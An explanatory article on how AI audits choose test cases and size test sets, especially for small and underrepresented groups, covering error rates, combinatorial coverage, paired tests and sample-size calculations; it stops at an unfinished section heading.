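# Test cases and scarce test data in AI audits, including for underrepresented groups

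## What is an AI audit, and what goes into a test case?

An AI audit is a structured assessment of a specific AI system against stated criteria, with documented findings. The system might be a program that ranks job applicants, a tool that flags hospital patients who are about to get worse, or a chatbot. The criteria might come from a law, a contract, a company's own policy or an advocacy group's view of what is fair.

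Audits have a much longer history in finance, food safety and healthcare than in AI, where the term still has no settled meaning. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, surveyed 341 academic audit studies along with the work of journalists, law firms, regulators and consultancies. They count an assessment as an audit only if it has a concrete target, is carried out by people separate from the team that built the target, and aims to hold someone accountable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, focus on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They want auditors to examine a company's security, records and way of making safety decisions, as well as its AI systems.

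Testing is only part of an audit on either account. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into identifying what harm to look for, setting the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the result. Test cases belong to the performance analysis, though the earlier stages largely determine which test cases anyone thinks to include.

### Who audits, and when

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits under European AI law, distinguishes three kinds of auditor: first-party auditors, who work for the developer; second-party auditors, who are contractors; and third-party auditors, who are independent and have no contract with the developer.

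Other writers classify auditors differently. A consultancy that a developer pays to test its hiring software is a second-party auditor in the scheme above and an "external" one in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Birhane and colleagues call it "internal" because they count any auditor with a contract with the audited company as internal. Raji, Xu and colleagues add in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that some people would call the same firm a third party. They also note that, by convention, investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits, although such outsiders have uncovered some of the worst failures. It is safer to ask who paid the auditor and who supplied the test data than to rely on the label.

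The arrangement affects what test data auditors can access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a company's own teams can usually inspect the model and its training data, while outside researchers can typically only enter inputs and observe the outputs. Raji and colleagues point out that employees and hired consultants have a conflict of interest and that the company may suppress or reshape what they report, so the people with the best access to the records are often the least free to publish unfavorable findings.

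Audits also differ in timing. A pre-deployment audit finishes before anyone uses the system on the people it is meant for. It can prevent harm, but its data must come from somewhere other than the system's own use. Vadlamani and colleagues write that such an audit misses changes in the population, users who adapt to the system, and unplanned uses. An audit after deployment can use real cases, but by then the errors have already affected people, and the developer must make repairs quickly while the system runs. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and its users change.

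An audit can come both before and after a tool's deployment, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit should use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. An employer that has never used the tool may use other employers' historical data, so the audit can come before that employer deploys the tool but after the tool has been used on other applicants. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the employer may use other test data and explain where it came from. A new tool has no historical data, so someone has to find or create the test cases.

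### The parts of a test case

A test case is one input to the system, together with a way to judge whether the output is acceptable. SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025) reproduces an engineering standard's definition, which lists inputs, execution conditions and expected results. Software testers call whatever supplies the expected result a test oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle is the arithmetic that gives the correct pay.

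The oracle is harder to find for a system that learned its behaviour from data. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains that such systems have no predefined expected values to compare with the actual ones. For example, nobody can write a rule that gives the right reading of every chest X-ray. The answer has to come from a recorded outcome, an expert's label or, in simpler tasks, a rule. Testers sometimes use a pseudo-oracle instead, an idea from the early 1980s in which they run several systems built for the same job on the same input and look for disagreements. But separate systems can make the same error, and systems that learned from similar records may well fail the same people.

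A machine-learning system can usually get one answer wrong and still be acceptable. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the course outline of an international body that certifies software testers, gives 95% accuracy for an image recogniser as an example of an acceptance criterion. An auditor therefore runs a collection of test cases, called the test set, and counts the errors.

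A disparity is a difference between groups in how often the system selects people or makes a given kind of error. To reveal one, an audit needs test cases that each have a realistic input, a correct answer and a group label. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) use much the same elements in their simulated audits in *Access Denied*.

A realistic input has the same fields filled in as the records the system would receive in use. Zaccour and colleagues trained models to predict enrolment in public health insurance and reoffending after release from prison, then removed fields from the audit data. Removing less important fields made little difference, but removing a single important one could mislead the auditor. A partial record of a person may therefore be a worse test input than it appears.

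The correct answer can be missing even when the record is complete. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant, no one learns how well they would have done the job. In other cases, the answer is recorded but doubtful. For the reoffending model, Zaccour and colleagues chose a measure that doesn't use recorded outcomes, because historical racial bias affects who gets re-arrested.

Group labels can also be missing. In the worked example that accompanies the hiring rule in *The Rules of the City of New York*, the tool assessed 250 people whose sex or race was not recorded, and every calculation excludes them.

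Each of these gaps leaves the auditor with something different:

| Missing from the test set | What the auditor can still calculate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic inputs from one group | Rates for the other groups | How the system treats that group |
| Correct answers | How often the system selects people in each group | How often it is wrong in each group |
| Group labels | Error rates for everyone together | Whether the errors fall on one group more than another |

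A hospital could have thousands of detailed records with known outcomes and still be unable to compare two ethnic groups because it never asked patients about their ethnicity, and more records of the same kind would not help.

### From errors to rates

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that raises an alert when a patient is about to deteriorate. An auditor runs it on the records of 1,000 past patients from group A, of whom 50 deteriorated. The tool raised an alert for 45 of them and missed 5. It also raised false alarms for 76 of the 950 patients who stayed stable. A confusion matrix sets out these counts:

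| Group A | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Stayed stable | 76 (false positives) | 874 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

The rates that auditors compare between groups all come from this table.

- **Selection rate:** everyone the system flags, divided by everyone it assesses. Here that is 121/1,000, or 12.1%.
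- **False negative rate**, or miss rate: false negatives divided by all who really deteriorated. Here that is 5/50, or 10%.
- **False positive rate:** false positives divided by all who really stayed stable. Here that is 76/950, or 8%.

Which type of error matters most depends on what happens to a person after a positive result. A hospital alert brings help, so the dangerous errors are missed cases. When a court tool wrongly flags someone as likely to reoffend, that false positive can lead to the person losing their freedom.

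The choice of measure can also determine an audit's result. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false positive rates were unfair to Black defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Both sides argued from the same underlying data, which is a good reason to set the criteria before testing starts.

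For group B, the auditor has only 20 patients, one of whom deteriorated, so the measured miss rate can only be 0% or 100%.

Suppose that, over many patients, the tool would miss 40% of deteriorations in group B, four times the rate in group A. It would still have a 60% chance of catching the one deteriorating patient in group B. The audit would therefore most likely show 0% missed in group B and 10% in group A, making the tool look better for the group it serves worse. If the tool were equally good for both groups, one such audit in ten would show it missing every deteriorating patient in group B. One deteriorating patient is far too few, and the number needed depends on the size of the gap the auditor hopes to detect.

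The figure of 20 patients in group B overstates the evidence about its miss rate. Miss rates are calculated only from patients who deteriorated, and there were 50 in group A and one in group B. Group B's false positive rate is based on the 19 patients who did not deteriorate, and its selection rate on all 20.

Selection rates are the easiest to measure because they use every person and don't require knowing the correct answers. New York City's hiring rule requires nothing more. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chose suitable people, so even a tool that picked applicants at random would tend to score close to 1.

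Selection rates are still unreliable for small groups. The same example includes 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selects 7, for an impact ratio of 0.789. That is just below the four-fifths (0.8) rule, the usual American warning line for discrimination in hiring. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The women make up well under 2% of the data, the cutoff below which the city lets auditors leave a category out of the ratios, provided they justify this and still publish the group's numbers.

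Larger samples can also mislead. In Zaccour and colleagues' reoffending simulation, the true gap between the selection rates of Black and White people was 7 percentage points. Yet the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500.

### Kinds of group and kinds of test set

Group B makes up about 2% of the hospital's test set. If it also makes up 2% of the hospital's patients, it is a small group, and the test set reflects its share accurately. If it makes up 12% of the patients, it is underrepresented, meaning its share of the test data is smaller than its share of the people the system serves. An auditor may be able to fix underrepresentation by sampling more fairly from the hospital's existing patients, but even a perfectly fair sample will include only a handful of people from a small group.

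A marginalised group is one at a social disadvantage, whatever its size. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, defines protected groups as historically disadvantaged or marginalised people at risk of discrimination. Such groups are not always scarce in the data. For example, Black people make up 57% of the parole records that Zaccour and colleagues used. A group can also be rare without being marginalised, as airline pilots would be in almost any hospital's records.

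Intersectional subgroups, people who share two or more attributes, are often the hardest to test because each added attribute divides the count again. The city's example has only 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, and splitting them by sex leaves 24 men and 17 women.

A test set can be representative or balanced. In a representative test set, each group has the same share as it has among the people the system serves. ISTQB asks for test data that represents what the system will handle in operation, and Galdon Clavell's checklist likewise has inspectors verify that the data represents the population concerned. A balanced test set deliberately includes similar numbers from each group, whatever their share of the population.

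A representative test set and a balanced one can give very different overall figures for the same tool. Suppose the alert tool misses 10% of deteriorating patients in group A and 40% in group B, that 5% of each group deteriorates, and that group B is 2% of patients. A large representative test set would show an overall miss rate of about 10.6%, which is correct for the hospital as a whole but does not reveal the higher miss rate in group B. A balanced set with 1,000 patients from each group would contain 50 deteriorating patients from each, and the tool would miss about 5 in group A and 20 in group B. This shows the gap between the groups, but the overall miss rate would be 25%, far above what the hospital would experience. An auditor who knows each group's true share of patients can weight the results to get the correct overall figure.

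Weighting cannot make up for patients missing from the data, though. If the hospital had only 20 records from group B, it could balance its test set by discarding 980 records from group A. The groups would then be equal in size, but each would include only about one patient who deteriorated.

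## How are test cases chosen when not every input can be tested?

The input space of an AI system is the set of all inputs it could receive in use, and it is almost always too large to test in full. For example, researchers often work with 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 shades, so there are about 10^1,888 possible pictures. Most are meaningless static, but nobody can list the ones that aren't. An auditor has to pick a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and argue that they represent the rest.

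### Why ordinary software testing transfers poorly

Testers of ordinary software can use input space partitioning, which means dividing the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and checking a few values from each. Suppose a payroll program's specification says to pay overtime for hours beyond 40 a week. A tester can check a few values up to 40 and a few above it, taking special care with 39, 40 and 41. If those results are right, the tester has good reason to trust the others. This method relies on a specification that settles which inputs belong together.

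A learned model has no such specification. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, explain that its requirements are often only implicit in its training data, so testers may not know in advance which conditions affect its performance. Two inputs that a person would put in the same class can produce different outputs. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, point out that misspellings, flipped characters and paraphrases can all cause a language model to make errors. A lane detector for cars might handle fog and motion blur separately but fail when both are present. A model that gives a correct alert for a 66-year-old hospital patient may not do so for a 67-year-old with the same readings.

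Passing a test also means less for a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, because the chatbot can answer a question well once and badly the next time. Ordinary code that passes a test will generally pass it again unless someone changes the code.

The lack of a test oracle, known as the oracle problem, affects ordinary software too. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, remark that 1,000 test inputs are of little help to a tester who can't determine what the program should produce for each. The problem is worse for AI, partly because people tend to build AI systems for jobs that no existing program can do, so none can supply the correct answers. Other tasks, such as translation, have many acceptable answers. *Statement 26*, the Australian Government's testing criteria for its agencies, includes two ways to test without an exact answer. The tester can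 compare the system with a reference, such as the manual process it replaces, or check whether its output follows a rule about how it should change when the input changes.

### Covering combinations of attributes

A tester who can't try every input can describe inputs by a short list of attributes and try to cover the combinations of their values. Even then, the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations.

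Combinatorial testing reduces the number of test cases by relying on the fact that most failures in ordinary software depend on only a few values at once. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. Across all the applications they looked at, no failure needed more than six. A tester can therefore use pairwise testing, which includes every pair of values in at least one test but leaves most of the full combinations untested.

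Ten yes-or-no attributes form 45 pairs of attributes. Each pair has four possible settings (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), so there are 180 settings to cover, and one test covers 45 of them at once. Twelve tests can include every setting three times over. The minimum is six, as this set for the hospital alert tool shows:

| Test | Over 65 | Female | Group B | Needs interpreter | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Wheelchair user | Emergency arrival | Arrived at night | First visit |
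|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

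Every column has "no" in test 1 and "yes" in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two columns are the same. Test 1 therefore covers no-no for every pair of columns. Any two sets of three tests drawn from five share at least one test, which covers yes-yes. Because the two sets are the same size but not identical, each column also has a "yes" where the other has a "no". There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so the table can have ten columns, one for each attribute. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives the general rule: N tests can cover the pairs of at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) yes-or-no attributes, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N rounded up and C counts the ways of choosing that many items from N − 1, so five tests can cover only four attributes.

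A test set that covers every pair of attribute values can still miss an intersectional subgroup. The table has women under 65, women from group B and members of group B under 65, but no woman under 65 from group B. Its six tests cover 660 of the 960 possible combinations of values for three attributes, or 69%. Kuhn and colleagues print an arrangement that covers every triple in 13 tests, but the number of tests grows faster when attributes have more values. For 20 attributes with five values each, they needed 444 tests to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all sets of four.

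A software tester can type in any values listed in the table, but an auditor who wants real records has to find a patient who matches them. For test 2, that patient is a woman over 65 from group B who has diabetes and kidney disease, needs an interpreter and has visited before. A hospital with 20 records from group B probably has no record of such a patient.

### Comparing one data set with another

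The usual measure of combinatorial coverage divides the number of combinations in a data set by the number that could possibly occur. Many of the possible ones never turn up in practice, such as a two-year-old on a retirement pension. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two data sets with each other instead. Their set difference coverage is the share of combinations in one data set that the other lacks. If T is the data from the place of use, S is the training data, and the subscript t marks the combinations of t attributes in each, then

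SDCC(T \ S) = (number of combinations in T_t but not in S_t) / (number of combinations in T_t).

A result of 0 means that the training data includes every combination found in T, and 1 means that it includes none.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, illustrate the point with a classifier for telling huskies from wolves. Its training photographs lacked huskies in snow and wolves in town, so it learned to detect snow. (The example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who deliberately trained such a classifier badly to see whether people would notice.) Suppose the training photographs contain only two pairs, wolf with snow and husky with grass, and the photographs from where the classifier will be used contain all four. Two of the four pairs are then new, so SDCC(T \ S) is 0.5. Checking one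 attribute at a time would not reveal the problem, because wolves, huskies, snow and grass all appear in the training data.

A test set split off from the same photographs would hide the fault, because the snow detector would get every picture right. The same could happen with people if, say, every group B patient in a hospital's training records had come through the emergency department. An auditor should therefore compare the test set with records from the place of use, and also with the training data if the developer will share it.

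Set difference coverage has had some success on real images. Researchers trained one model to recognise aircraft in satellite pictures of Southern California and another on pictures of Northern California, then tested each on the other region. The southern model lost accuracy in the north, but the northern model lost none in the south. This was surprising because the southern set was about twice as large, with 21,151 images against 10,849, according to Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. Set difference coverage offers an explanation, as the northern images included 98% of the pairs of attributes found in the southern ones, while the southern images included only 88% of the northern pairs. A single pair of regions is limited evidence for the measure, but it does show how a larger data set can be less useful.

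### Paired tests

Combinatorial methods help an auditor choose inputs, but they don't solve the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for each input. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor only needs to know that two inputs should get the same output. The auditor takes an input, changes one attribute that shouldn't affect the output, and compares the two results. This expected match between outputs is an example of what computer scientists call a metamorphic relation.

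Social scientists used a similar method on human employers long before anyone applied it to AI. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs, which they randomly assigned typically White or typically Black names. The CVs with White names drew about 50% more calls from employers than those with Black names.

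To test a hiring tool this way, an auditor could take 500 real CVs and make two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Suppose the tool selects only the man in 30 pairs, selects only the woman in 10, and treats both copies alike in the other 460. If neither sex had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about one in 450 such audits. With a chatbot, the auditor should also submit some identical copies to learn how often its answer changes when the input is the same.

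A paired test, like an impact ratio, doesn't show whether the tool chooses suitable people. The auditor also has to decide which attributes should make no difference, and this can be contentious. For example, a hospital tool may be right to rate an 80-year-old at higher risk than a 30-year-old with the same temperature.

Auditors can run paired tests for an underrepresented group without any real records from that group, by taking records from group A, changing the label to group B and running the tool again. But changing the label doesn't reproduce differences that exist only in real records from group B, such as symptoms that nurses may record less fully or sensor readings that may be less accurate on darker skin. A tool could therefore pass thousands of paired tests and still miss far more deteriorating patients in group B than in group A.

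### Templates and tests written by language models

Templates let a tester turn one handwritten test into many. A sentence with three blanks that take 10, 20 and 5 alternatives yields 1,000 versions. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020, made this systematic for language models. The tester lists the abilities a model should have, such as understanding negation, and writes tests for each. Some tests are simple sentences with a known answer. Others change the input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as swapping a name, or should shift it in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the output more favourable.

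In 2022, Parrish and colleagues used templates to build the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests models for stereotypes. A typical question describes an older and a younger person and asks which is forgetful. In one version the text gives no way to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that names the older person is relying on a stereotype. Another version contains the answer, which tests whether the model still follows the text when it contradicts the stereotype. Because the researchers wrote the text, they knew the correct answer to every question.

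BBQ has 58,492 questions, but they come from a few hundred templates, so many of them repeat the same situation with different people. It covers nine kinds of social group, including age, disability and religion, and two combinations of these kinds. The researchers chose stereotypes that are familiar in the English-speaking United States, so a model's score on BBQ is weak evidence of how it handles prejudices common in Nigeria or India.

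Language models can also write the tests. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used models to generate 154 data sets, and the people they hired to check the results agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic combined this approach with paired tests. They used a language model to generate decisions that someone might hand over to AI, such as whether to approve a loan, and to write a template for each one. They then filled in each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups. This produced 135 versions of each of 70 decisions, or 9,450 questions. The researchers could compare answers across versions without having to decide which answers were correct.

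Having a model write tests takes little effort, but someone still has to check them. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers on testing, describes a study of programs that generate test inputs automatically. The inputs often looked valid, but their labels were frequently no longer correct. Models may also have little information about groups that seldom appear in writing. Such a model is poorly placed to write the questions that members of those groups would ask, and the model being tested may have the same gaps.

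### Does higher coverage find more errors?

Raising coverage is worth the work only if it exposes errors that a simpler test set would miss. There is good evidence that it does in ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues tried combinatorial tests on 41 versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance module in which other researchers had planted faults. Pairwise tests detected 53% of the faults, and tests of combinations of up to five values detected all of them.

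From 2017 onwards, researchers applied the idea to the inside of neural networks. A network is made up of small computing units called neurons, and neuron coverage is the share of them that at least one test activates. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that faulty behaviour could still turn up after tests had activated every neuron. In the same year, Li and colleagues argued that high-coverage test sets found many errors mainly because they were full of adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the model. When they used natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of mistakes. They also pointed out that most of the combinations a coverage measure counts correspond to no natural input.

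Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, set out to refute this. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: which digit it was, whether the digit contained a closed loop, how dark the image was, and which of 25 regions it fell into on a second network's map of the images' overall appearance. They then calculated set difference coverage in both directions for pairs of attributes, and compared the network's accuracy on images whose pairs had all appeared in training with its accuracy on images with at least one new pair.

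| Rotation | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, no new pair | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 4% | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 6% | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 9% | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 15% | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 25% | 7% | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 28% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

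Cody and colleagues stress that accuracy falls steadily as the figure in the second column rises. This is only limited evidence of a link, because rotating the images further would change both numbers even if neither affected the other. The third column, which measures how much of the new data the network had never seen, barely changes while accuracy falls sharply. The last two columns are stronger evidence because they compare images at the same angle, and the network did much worse on those with an unfamiliar pair.

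Even so, the experiment doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because they measured neuron activity, while Cody and colleagues measured image attributes. Cody and colleagues reply that the input data is in effect the network's first layer. But both findings can be true, since neuron coverage may be a poor guide to errors even if unfamiliar combinations in the input are a useful one.

Later work mostly supports that reading. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many measures based on a network's internals were not sensitive to either the variety of a test set or its ability to find defects. Guo and colleagues review 19 empirical studies, most of them unfavorable to neuron coverage. The main exception is surprise coverage, which measures how unusual a network's internal response to an input is compared with its responses to the training data.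 Several studies linked it to errors, though it was less sensitive to the variety of a test set. A 2025 study in the same review found that some coverage measures correlated with errors, but that the correlations appeared or disappeared depending on the size of the test set and the data used.

Two of the surveyed results matter especially for underrepresented groups. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found no strong positive correlation between coverage and measures of fairness. Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied methods for shrinking a test set while keeping it informative, and found that earlier methods had dropped some classes of input, which made accuracy estimates worse. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) suggests that a high coverage score can mislead because a test set that activates nearly everything the model has learned may have the same biases as the training data.

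Arif and colleagues (2026) instead use simple tests to predict the results of complicated ones. Suppose a tester can alter a picture in three ways (contrast, scale and blur), each at six levels of severity including none. That gives 6^3, or 216, tests. One leaves the picture alone, 15 make one change, 75 make two and 125 make all three. If the changes acted independently, and the model was right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under each one alone, it would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the time under all three. Changes often interact, so their program, TestifAI, runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and trains a second model on the results to predict the other 125.

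Across four image tasks and one language task, the predictions for whole sets of tests were off by less than 7% overall and needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. The largest error for any one region was about 11 percentage points, in the region where every change was severe. This supports the old idea that tests of one or two factors reveal a lot about larger combinations, at least for average accuracy. But the experiments used changes that a program can apply to any picture. They didn't test whether results for women and results for disabled people predict results for disabled women.

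### Choosing test cases for a chatbot

People can type anything into a chatbot, in any language, and continue for as many turns as they like. Guo and colleagues write that coverage methods for GPT-style language models remain largely unexplored, so auditors have no standard measure and must define for themselves what the test set should cover. They usually start with a grid of topics, languages and types of user.

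An auditor testing a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions might start by listing 20 topics, based on the chatbot's intended uses, the questions staff already receive, and the mistakes that would do most harm. *Statement 26* recommends tracing test cases back to requirements, design and risks to find gaps, and the topic list is a good place to do this. The auditor might then choose the ten languages patients speak most often and six types of user, including a worried parent, a carer, someone who reads with difficulty and someone who dictates messages through speech recognition.

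The grid of 20 topics, 10 languages and 6 user types has 1,200 cells. Covering every pair takes at least 200 prompts, one for each combination of topic and language, and 200 are enough if the auditor rotates the user types through them. Before running each prompt, the auditor should write down what an acceptable answer must contain, such as advice to call an ambulance for chest pain. *Statement 26* warns that one run may not settle whether a system with variable output has passed. Running each prompt five times would produce 1,000 answers in ten languages, all of which someone would have to read.

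Those 200 prompts cover 100% of the pairs and 17% of the cells. An auditor could truthfully report either number.

Auditors also have to decide how to write the prompts for each cell. Translating 20 English questions into Somali is quick, but Somali speakers may describe their symptoms differently, mix in English words or ask about other things. Prompts written by speakers of each language are better, though some auditors use simulated users instead. A result for one kind of input also may not hold for another. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, make this point about robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change, and want auditors to state the scope and limits of each conclusion. For example, 200 prompts can begin to support the claim that a system gave acceptable advice on 20 topics in these ten languages,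 but not the claim that it is safe for patients.

### What a coverage figure leaves out

Coverage depends on the tester's list of attributes, and leaving one off can't lower the score. If the hospital forgets that some patients write in Tigrinya, the chatbot's coverage stays at 100%. In early experiments, Cody and colleagues left out the attribute for an image's overall appearance, and the correlation between coverage and error vanished because rotating a digit hardly changed the remaining attributes.

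An experiment can show which attributes matter. Lanus and Freeman describe one on aircraft images in which the researchers trained a series of models, each time leaving out one combination of attributes, and tested every model on images that included all the combinations. Image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were correct. The season affected only how many it found, and the camera angle affected neither. An outside auditor can rarely retrain a system repeatedly. The method also works only for attributes that someone has recorded, and a hospital may have no record of which patients had a relative answering questions for them.

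Combinatorial coverage also misses variation within groups. It needs a limited set of values, so a tester has to sort ages and other continuous measurements into bands. "Over 65" includes both a 66-year-old who runs marathons and a 95-year-old with dementia, and testing either one counts as covering the band. Similarly, testing one Vietnamese patient counts as covering "Asian", even in a hospital where most of the Asian patients have family from Pakistan.

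Lanus and Freeman note that the early coverage measures also recorded only whether a combination was present, although how often it appears matters to systems that learn from statistics. Under those measures, the hospital's test set already covers deteriorating patients from group B because it contains one. Work on measures that count frequency is still preliminary.

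## How many test cases does it take to find a gap for a small group?

The hospital's sample includes only one deteriorating patient from group B. To work out how many are enough, the auditor must first decide what size of gap the test should detect and how often the test may give the wrong answer.

### The sample-size formula

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapt a calculation that medical researchers use to plan clinical trials. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest gap they would accept, which may be zero. The significance level, conventionally 5%, is the probability that the test indicates a gap beyond the tolerance when there isn't one. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size when it exists. Auditors commonly aim for 80%, which means they would miss such a gap one time in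 five.

Suppose the alert tool misses 10% of deteriorating patients in group A and 20% in group B. The auditor sets the tolerance at zero and tests m deteriorating patients from each group.

1. A measured rate varies from sample to sample. If the true rate is p, the variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/m, which is 0.09/m for group A and 0.16/m for group B.
2. The variance of the measured gap is the sum of the two, 0.25/m. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.5/√m.
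3. If the true rates were equal, the measured gap would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95% of samples. The auditor reports a gap only when the measured one is larger than that, which keeps false alarms to 5%.
4. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, 80% of measured gaps will be above 10 points minus 0.84 standard errors. For those 80% to clear the line in step 3, 10 points must be at least 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors.

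Setting 2.80 × 0.5/√m equal to 0.10 gives m = 196.2, so the auditor needs 197 deteriorating patients from each group. The general formula also allows for groups of different sizes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A²/f + σ_B²/(1 − f)) / (τ − t)²

Here n is the total number of test cases, f is the share of them from group A, τ is the gap the auditor wants to detect, and t is the tolerance. Each group has its own variance for a single test case, σ² (0.09 and 0.16 in the example). The 1.96 depends on the significance level, and the 0.84 depends on the power.

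The formula slightly overestimates the number of patients needed. Singh and colleagues look for a gap in only one direction, against the disadvantaged group, but the formula uses 1.96, the value for a 5% false alarm rate across both directions. Testing in one direction requires only 1.64, which lowers the number to 155 patients per group.

If 5% of patients deteriorate, an audit needs 3,940 patients from each group to find 197 who do. If group B makes up 2% of admissions, a random sample needs 197,000 admissions to include 3,940 patients from group B. Selection rates use every patient, so telling a rate of 20% from one of 10% takes only 197 patients per group.

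The required number also rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| True miss rate in group B (10% in group A) | Deteriorating patients per group | All patients per group | Admissions in a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29 | 580 | 29,000 |
| 20% | 197 | 3,940 | 197,000 |
| 15% | 683 | 13,660 | 683,000 |
| 12% | 3,839 | 76,780 | 3,839,000 |

The first row is only a rough guide. The formula assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve, but 29 patients from group A would produce only about three misses, which is too few for that assumption to be accurate.

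Singh and colleagues applied the formula to a model that uses American census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The selection rates of White and Black people differed by 9 percentage points, and detecting a gap that size takes 855 people in total. The model correctly identified 79% of White high earners and 68% of Black ones, a gap that takes 1,379 people to detect. A third measure, how often the model is right when it predicts a low income, differed by 0.3 points. Detecting that gap would take 846,671 people, about 22 times as many as the test data contained. Few people would care about a gap that small, so the auditor should decide which gaps matter before calculating the sample size.

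The auditor also has to guess the error rates in advance, since the variances depend on them. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the guess on the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. They warn that using a pilot's results to design the main sample can bias the final estimate, and recommend combining the two sets of results in a way that corrects for the bias.

### Dividing the tests between groups

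An audit needs the fewest test cases when it divides them between groups in proportion to each group's standard deviation, σ, so the group with more variable results gets more of them. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the hospital example, σ is 0.3 for group A and 0.4 for group B, so the best split is 3 to 4, or 165 deteriorating patients from group A and 220 from group B. That is 385 patients in total, compared with 394 for an equal split, so equal numbers are nearly as efficient here.

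The split can be more uneven when the outcome is rarer in one group. If 2.5% of group B's patients deteriorated, compared with 5% of group A's, about 65% of the patients tested should come from group B.

Neyman allocation treats every record as equally easy to get, but records from a small group are usually harder to get. A random sample of the hospital's admissions contains 49 patients from group A for each one from group B, and the auditor has no reason to discard the extra ones. If they all stay in the test set, group A's miss rate is known almost exactly, and the auditor needs about 127 deteriorating patients from group B instead of 197. This reduces the sample to about 127,000 admissions. More data on group A cannot reduce the number needed from group B below 126, because the uncertainty about group B's own miss rate remains.

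### Intersections thin the data

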